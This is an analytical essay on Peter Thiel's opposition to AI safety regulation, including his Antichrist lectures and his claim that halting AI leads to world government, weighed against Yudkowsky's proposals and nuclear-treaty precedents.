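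LessWrong readers made a similar complaint in their discussion of *Peter Thiel’s speech at Oxford Debating Union on technological stagnation, Nuclear weapons*. One pointed out that Thiel had neither argued against the technical case for AI risk nor referred to anyone else's argument against it. Another sided with Thiel and thought people should keep building and deal with side effects along the way, since they would be better equipped to judge the dangers of advanced AI when it arrived. A third replied that being better equipped might not be enough. Thiel barely addressed this point, which is the main disagreement. At Stanford he had said that with a superhuman AGI "you will never know that it's aligned", and he called this a very deep problem. It was unclear whether he was agreeing with the institute or describing how its members had talked themselves into despair.

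### The warning to Altman and the Rogan interview

By late 2023 Thiel was worried about Yudkowsky's influence inside the AI companies. At a dinner in Los Angeles that November, he told Altman that Yudkowsky had "programmed" half the people at OpenAI to believe in AI doom, according to Hagey's biography of Altman. Days later OpenAI's board fired Altman, which seemed to support the warning. Two of the directors had ties to effective altruism, but the board's stated complaint was that Altman had not been candid with it, and much of the evidence came from his own senior executives. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board brought him back, which it did within a week. So many of them probably wouldn't have signed if half the staff had been Yudkowsky's followers.

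Thiel told the podcaster Joe Rogan in August 2024 that AI companies would probably promise to be careful and then cut corners, and he acknowledged that effective altruists argued the same thing. But he objected to their remedy, singling out "global compute governance", meaning worldwide control of the computing power needed for advanced AI. He said that the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, was promoting this idea, and that it "sounds even worse" than the danger it was meant to prevent.

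When Rogan said that regulators weren't good at regulating anything, Thiel replied that they were very good at stopping things. He blamed regulation for the lack of progress on dementia in 40 or 50 years, and expected AI to slow down a lot if an agency like the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines, regulated it. He thought computing had escaped such regulation because what happened on the internet mostly stayed there. AI would affect the physical world, so he expected regulators to treat it more like a drug than a video game. He granted that the FDA had done a good job on thalidomide, a sedative that caused birth defects. A commenter on *Thiel on AI & Racing with China* pointed out that this success came before the FDA's standards were tightened, so it doesn't show that the stricter rules were needed.

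Thiel used nuclear power as his model for what might happen to AI. He thinks the turning point was India's nuclear test in the mid-1970s, which showed how easily a country could turn civilian reactor technology into a bomb. Governments could then have allowed reactors in some countries but not others, which was hard to justify, or set up a world authority, which he also disliked. Instead they regulated nuclear power until new plants were too expensive to build. Thiel regrets the result, but he told Rogan that if every technology had kept accelerating, perhaps "the whole world would be blown up" by now. This is a large concession from someone who attacks AI safety for slowing things down.

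Thiel didn't expect his side to win. "I don't like the Effective Altruist people, I don't like the luddites," he said, but he thought this time they were "winning the arguments". He meant that the public found the frightening story about AI more persuasive, and he predicted that governments would regulate or outlaw the technology. He partly blamed Silicon Valley for doing a poor job of explaining why AI would be good for ordinary people. If the best story AI's supporters could tell was that humans were heading for the glue factory like old horses, he said, "that probably makes me want to become a luddite too".

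## What do Thiel's Antichrist lectures say about AI safety, and does the argument hold?

In four private lectures in San Francisco in September and October 2025, Thiel argued that people who want to stop AI are preparing the way for a global dictatorship, and he named Yudkowsky as one of them. He is right that Yudkowsky wants a worldwide halt backed by force. But his argument is much weaker against AI safety in general, because most proposed rules would not need a world government and Thiel never shows that the danger Yudkowsky fears is small.

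### The lectures

ACTS 17 Collective, a nonprofit that promotes Christianity in the technology industry, hosted the lectures. Each lasted about two hours, and the event listing described them as off the record. Thiel gave the last one on 6 October. Four days later, The Washington Post's *What billionaire Peter Thiel said in his private ‘Antichrist lectures’* (2025) reported on recordings of the lectures.

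In Christian tradition, the Antichrist is a false saviour who rules the world shortly before it ends. Thiel said in the first lecture that in the 17th or 18th century the Antichrist would have been a Dr. Strangelove, a scientist doing evil, crazy science. Today the Antichrist would be "a Luddite who wants to stop all science", someone "like Greta or Eliezer", according to Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is Someone Like This AI Doomer*. Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025) quotes a recording of the second lecture, in which Thiel called Greta Thunberg, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom "legionnaires of the Antichrist" who argue for world government to stop science.

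"Legionnaire" fits Thiel's argument better than "Antichrist", since Yudkowsky doesn't govern anything. Thiel also expects the Antichrist to be a youthful conqueror, because Christ and Alexander the Great both died at about 33, and Yudkowsky had just turned 46. Thiel allowed that 66 might be the new 33, according to *Peter Thiel says Antichrist ‘Wants a Nobel Peace Prize.‘* in The Nerd Reich, a hostile newsletter that quotes the transcripts at length. The claim worth testing is that Yudkowsky is unintentionally helping some future ruler.

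### From Paris to Nashville

Thiel had been giving versions of this talk since at least 2023. That year he told a Paris audience that fear of real dangers, including runaway AI, had left the modern world open to something worse, according to Reader Supported News' *The Real Stakes, and Real Story, of Peter Thiel's Antichrist Obsession*.

Thiel draws on René Girard, a literary scholar he knew at Stanford, who read the Bible's apocalyptic prophecies as predictions of what people would do to each other with ever stronger weapons. On that reading, a secular person can take the prophecies seriously too. Thiel also uses the idea of the katechon, the force that holds back the Antichrist in one of St Paul's letters. He thinks anti-communism played this part in the Cold War. He regards the United States as the natural candidate for both katechon and Antichrist, because it is the centre of both globalisation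 and resistance to it.

Thiel had already made most of the argument in two interviews he recorded for the Hoover Institution in October 2024. In the second, *Part II*, he said the Antichrist would probably present himself as a great humanitarian, even "as an effective altruist". In June 2025 he gave the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat a secular version, which Genealogies of Modernity quotes in *On Not Counting on the Katechon, Part I*. He said that if people are going to discuss existential risks, they should include "the one-world totalitarian state", which he called another type of bad singularity.

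Thiel's two essays with Sam Wolfe in the religious journal First Things contain little about AI. The first, *Voyages to the End of the World* (2025), is about whether science will summon or suppress the Antichrist, explored through Francis Bacon, Jonathan Swift, the superhero comic *Watchmen* and a Japanese manga about pirates. In *Watchmen*, a billionaire fakes an alien invasion that kills millions of New Yorkers, and the frightened superpowers set up a world government. The essay changes the slogan of a 1946 film about the atom bomb, "One world or none?", to "Antichrist or Armageddon?" and gives the Christian's answer as "Neither".

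The second essay, *The Pope and the Antichrist* (First Things, July 2026), argues that Pope Benedict XVI believed he was living in the end times and suspected the theologian Hans Küng, who wanted a common ethic for all religions. It mentions AI once, in a list of things young people fear, and doesn't discuss AI regulation.

Thiel attacked the current pope, Leo XIV, in speeches. The National Catholic Reporter noted that he repeated the lectures a few blocks from the Vatican in March 2026, and that the Catholic universities first associated with them later denied any official involvement. In May, Leo issued an encyclical that said AI "must be disarmed" and called for more international regulation. Nolan (2026), in *Peter Thiel Accuses Pope Leo of Serving as Chinese Communist Agent*, reports that Thiel told the Aspen Ideas Festival on 30 June that Leo was unintentionally serving China. Constantin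 (2026), in *Peter Thiel says Pope Leo’s call to regulate AI helps China*, quotes his reason: "The Communist Party of China is not going to listen to the pope." By that reasoning, rules would slow only the United States.

Thiel gave another series of lectures in Nashville in October 2026. *Peter Thiel says Obama and Pope Leo are exploiting AI fears* (Tuddenham, 2026) reports that he accused both men of exploiting AI's unpopularity and described regulation as a step toward "one world government". *PETER THIEL WARNS THAT A FUTURE DEMOCRATIC PRESIDENT WHO WANTS TO REGULATE* (Uniting Now, 2026), from a partisan newsletter citing leaked recordings, says he now imagined the Antichrist as a future Democratic president. In *Peter Thiel is a ROME Guy, No Surprise* (VisuNews, 2026), a reporter who attended had the impression that Thiel was hedging his bets.

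Thiel objects that AI rules would lead to world government, and also that they would slow only the United States because China would ignore them. These objections are hard to reconcile, since a world government would have to bind China too, and its rules would then slow both countries. He could reply that the United States would restrict itself first and leave China to dominate everyone else. That is a good reason to insist that China sign any agreement, but it isn't an objection to one China has signed.

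### The argument in five steps

Without most of the theology, the argument runs like this:

1. A would-be world ruler has to give people a reason to submit. Fear of catastrophe supplies one, so he will promise "peace and safety".
2. A society that stops growing turns into a fight over fixed shares, and it drifts toward authoritarian rule.
3. AI is nearly the only technology still advancing quickly, so stopping it means stagnation.
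4. Anyone, anywhere, could carry on building AI, so stopping it takes enforcement everywhere.
5. People who demand this are helping to build a world state, whatever they intend.

Thiel told the Hoover Institution that such a state would be irreversible, but human extinction would be too. He also thinks people should worry about such a state more than about Armageddon, "because no one's worried about it". Neglect can be a reason to study a danger, but it doesn't make the danger more likely. The danger is also less neglected than he says. *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a 2008 collection that Bostrom co-edited, includes a chapter on totalitarianism by the economist Bryan Caplan.

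### Does fear produce world government?

Thiel's argument starts from a plot hole in Vladimir Solovyov's story of 1900 and Robert Hugh Benson's novel *Lord of the World*. In both, a charming stranger takes over the world with little more than speeches, and it is unclear why people would submit to him. Thiel thinks the atom bomb supplied a reason, because people who expect annihilation will accept almost anything that promises to prevent it.

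The years after 1945 are a fair test of Thiel's argument, and they count against it. The United States had just dropped atomic bombs on two cities. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the bomb's design, agreed that there could be no permanent peace without world government, and Wendell Willkie's *One World* had been a huge bestseller. Yet no world government formed, because the United States and the Soviet Union feared each other at least as much as they feared the bomb. Fear often does expand governments at home, and *Reason* compares the lectures to *Crisis and Leviathan*, the historian Robert Higgs's book on that subject. But between rival countries, fear can just as easily make each side keep its weapons.

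The biblical support is also thin. The verse Thiel cites, 1 Thessalonians 5:3, says that people will be talking of peace and safety when sudden destruction comes, but it doesn't say that the phrase is the Antichrist's slogan.

Thiel's claim about growth is more plausible. An economy growing by 2% a year doubles in 35 years, so everyone can end up with more. In an economy that doesn't grow, one person can gain only what another loses, and Thiel expects politics there to become "much more autocratic, much more totalitarian". But he dates stagnation to around 1970, and over the next three decades dictatorships fell in Spain, Portugal, South Korea, most of Latin America and eastern Europe. Japan has grown by less than 1% a year on average since the early 1990s and is still a democracy, though a century of zero growth might be worse than thirty years of slow growth.

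### Is AI the only thing still advancing?

*EA as Antichrist*, a summary of Thiel's views posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that he sees AI as the only promising way out of stagnation. As part of his evidence for stagnation, he calculates that if there are 100 times as many PhDs as in 1924 and science moves no faster, the average PhD is 99% less productive. This calculation doesn't show whether regulation is to blame. Thiel grants that Tyler Cowen may be right that scientists have already made the easy discoveries, in which case research would have slowed under any rules.

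"Nearly the only" is also an overstatement. Since 2010 the price of solar panels has dropped around 90%, and drug companies have produced mRNA vaccines and effective drugs for obesity. SpaceX, which Thiel's firm backed, lands and reuses its rockets.

In 2024 Thiel put AI "on par with the Internet in the late 90s", and he told Douthat much the same in June 2025. He wasn't sure that this would be enough to end the stagnation. His estimate of AI's economic effect has held up rather well. Jason Furman's "The AI Boom's Two Engines" (November 2026) estimated that building data centres had raised American GDP by about 0.3% so far, or 0.6% including the accompanying stock market boom. Furman called the signs of productivity gains "debatable and not large".

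The estimate was much too low for mathematics. The internet of the 1990s helped mathematicians send each other papers, whereas in October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about what approximations computers can find efficiently (Scott Aaronson, "The Mathocalypse", October 2026).

If AI goes on to do the same for medicine or energy, halting it will mean giving up far more than Thiel assumed in 2025, which strengthens his argument. It also strengthens Yudkowsky's, because a machine that beats specialists at their own problems is closer to what he fears. If the lower estimate is right, AI is less frightening, but halting it also means giving up less. Thiel's argument holds only if the benefits of AI grow faster than its dangers, and he gives no reason to expect that.

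### What would it take to stop AI?

Yudkowsky's proposals are the best evidence for Thiel's fourth step. In Time magazine in March 2023, he called for governments to shut down all the large computer clusters that train AI, with no exceptions for militaries. He said they should also track every advanced chip sold and be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear war. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Nate Soares, came out the day after Thiel's first lecture. It proposes a ban on owning more than eight of the most advanced chips of 2024 without international monitoring.

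Thiel told the Hoover Institution that stopping AI would mean having to "monitor every keystroke everywhere". That is an exaggeration for now, because training the strongest models takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, in buildings that use as much electricity as a town, and only a handful of companies can make the chips. Inspectors could count chips instead of monitoring keystrokes.

A halt would get harder to enforce over time. As programmers find more efficient methods, they need fewer chips for the same result, so either the limit on chips has to keep falling or someone has to stop the research. A draft treaty that MIRI researchers published in November 2025 would restrict some AI research as well as training, and enforcing the research restrictions would mean monitoring what scientists work on. Thiel overstates how much surveillance a halt would need at the start, but he is probably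 right that a permanent one would eventually require extensive surveillance.

Thiel is wrong that Yudkowsky wants to stop all science. Yudkowsky wants to stop one line of research, and in Time he considered an exception for narrow AI in biology. Most people in AI safety ask for much less than he does. A national law that requires companies to test their models or report accidents could be enforced without airstrikes or foreign inspectors.

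### Is a treaty a world state?

Thiel fears a world state partly because nobody could leave it. He compares it to "East Germany with no escape" and says it would have very high taxes. A treaty on AI chips would not set taxes or close borders, so the last step of his argument needs some reason to think that such a treaty would lead to a world state.

Nuclear weapons are the closest precedent. Almost every country has joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, under which international inspectors visit reactors. The inspectors haven't become a government, nor have they stopped every country from building a bomb. India, Pakistan and Israel built bombs outside the treaty, and North Korea left it and then tested one. When countries have used force against nuclear programmes, as Israel did in Iraq in 1981 and the United States did in Iran in June 2025, they have acted on their own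 behalf. Even the airstrikes in Yudkowsky's proposal could therefore come from an alliance of strong countries, which might be frightening but would not be a world state.

Yudkowsky's treaty would have to work better than the nuclear one, though. The world has survived four countries building nuclear weapons despite that treaty, but he thinks a single superintelligence built anywhere would kill everyone. His enforcers would need more power than nuclear inspectors have, and Thiel can reasonably ask who would control them.

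The drug and nuclear regulators Thiel complained about to Joe Rogan are national bodies, so they don't support his argument. If they stopped progress as thoroughly as he says, stopping progress doesn't require a world state.

His best example comes from finance. In the third lecture, he said that governments had spent 25 years building an "incredible machinery of tax treaties, financial surveillance, and sanctions architecture", which makes it hard to hide money anywhere. This shows that narrow agreements can add up to a worldwide system that no electorate chose. But Thiel also mentioned that the United States stays outside the main agreement for sharing account information, and a world state would hardly have let its most powerful country exempt itself.

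The proposals governments had made by the end of 2026 were far from any of this. UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted countries to agree within a year on a global framework with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, "UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year", November 2026). Britain proposed a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks (UK Prime Minister's Office, "We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI", November 2026). Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call, which promises outside testing "where appropriate" but sets no common limits on risk. Neither the United States nor China signed it (The Next Web, "AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth", November 2026). These efforts look more like the United Nations than like first steps, though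 Thiel could argue otherwise. He and Peter Robinson, his Hoover interviewer, discussed the UN as Franklin Roosevelt's failed attempt at a world parliament.

Thiel doesn't reject all international agreements. He told Robinson that trade treaties should "always be negotiated by people who don't believe in free trade", because believers neglect the details. The same advice would suit an AI treaty, since sceptical negotiators could insist on an expiry date, a narrow list of banned activities and a right to withdraw.

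### Surveillance, money and scripture

AI can also help a dictator, for example by listening to every conversation his secret police record. Faster progress in AI might therefore bring Thiel's world state closer. This objection applies to Palantir, which Thiel co-founded. The company had won more than $113 million in federal contracts under the Trump administration by September 2025, and thirteen former employees had signed a letter of protest, according to Fortune's *Peter Thiel is delivering 4 private sold-out lectures at a club* (2025). In the lectures, Thiel conceded that companies like PayPal and Palantir get "partially co-opted", but said they would never be "simply in sync with DC". That is not very reassuring, because a dictator could use their software even if the companies disagreed with him.

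Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, observes that Thiel's Antichrist looks exactly like the people who want to regulate Thiel. Palantir depends on light regulation, and Founders Fund owns stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic. These interests are a reason to check his claims carefully, but they don't show that the claims are false, just as MIRI's need for donations doesn't show that AI is safe.

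Lichtenberg's other, stronger objection is that calling the people who regulate AI legionnaires of the Antichrist makes it impossible to discuss in good faith whether a particular rule is well designed. The historian Matthew Avery Sutton, quoted in The Week's *Religion*, adds that compromise becomes "complicity" once people see their opponents as Satanic agents. Thiel would answer that he accuses nobody of evil intent, and he did tell his audience to think for themselves. But he could have called regulators mistaken without linking them to the Antichrist.

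Theologians have mostly been unimpressed by Thiel's argument. Douglas Farrow, in *Corrupting the Katechon*, argues that "Antichrist or Armageddon?" is not a biblical dilemma, because in the Bible the Antichrist both brings about Armageddon and meets his end in it. A theologian writing for USC Dornsife points out that Paul never says what the restraining force is, which leaves Thiel free to supply his own answer. Yudkowsky also objected on religious grounds in his reply to the Post, which The Nerd Reich reprints. He said his understanding was that authorities from several denominations considered Thiel's views on AI regulation incompatible with conventional Christian belief. His reply did not address the question of a world state.

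Joe Lonsdale, who co-founded Palantir with Thiel, thinks readers should hear Thiel out whatever they believe about the Bible. In *Taking Thiel Seriously on the Antichrist*, Lonsdale points to Thiel's early bets on Facebook and Donald Trump. Those bets show that Thiel can spot what others miss, but neither tested his judgement about AI or world government. Lonsdale is right that the argument doesn't depend on scripture. A secular reader can share Thiel's fear of a power that nobody can escape or remove, and still want to know what he would do if Yudkowsky turned out to be right about superintelligence. Thiel told the Hoover Institution that he wanted "some narrow path" between the two disasters. A year later in San Francisco, he declined to give his audience a "systematic formula" for finding it.
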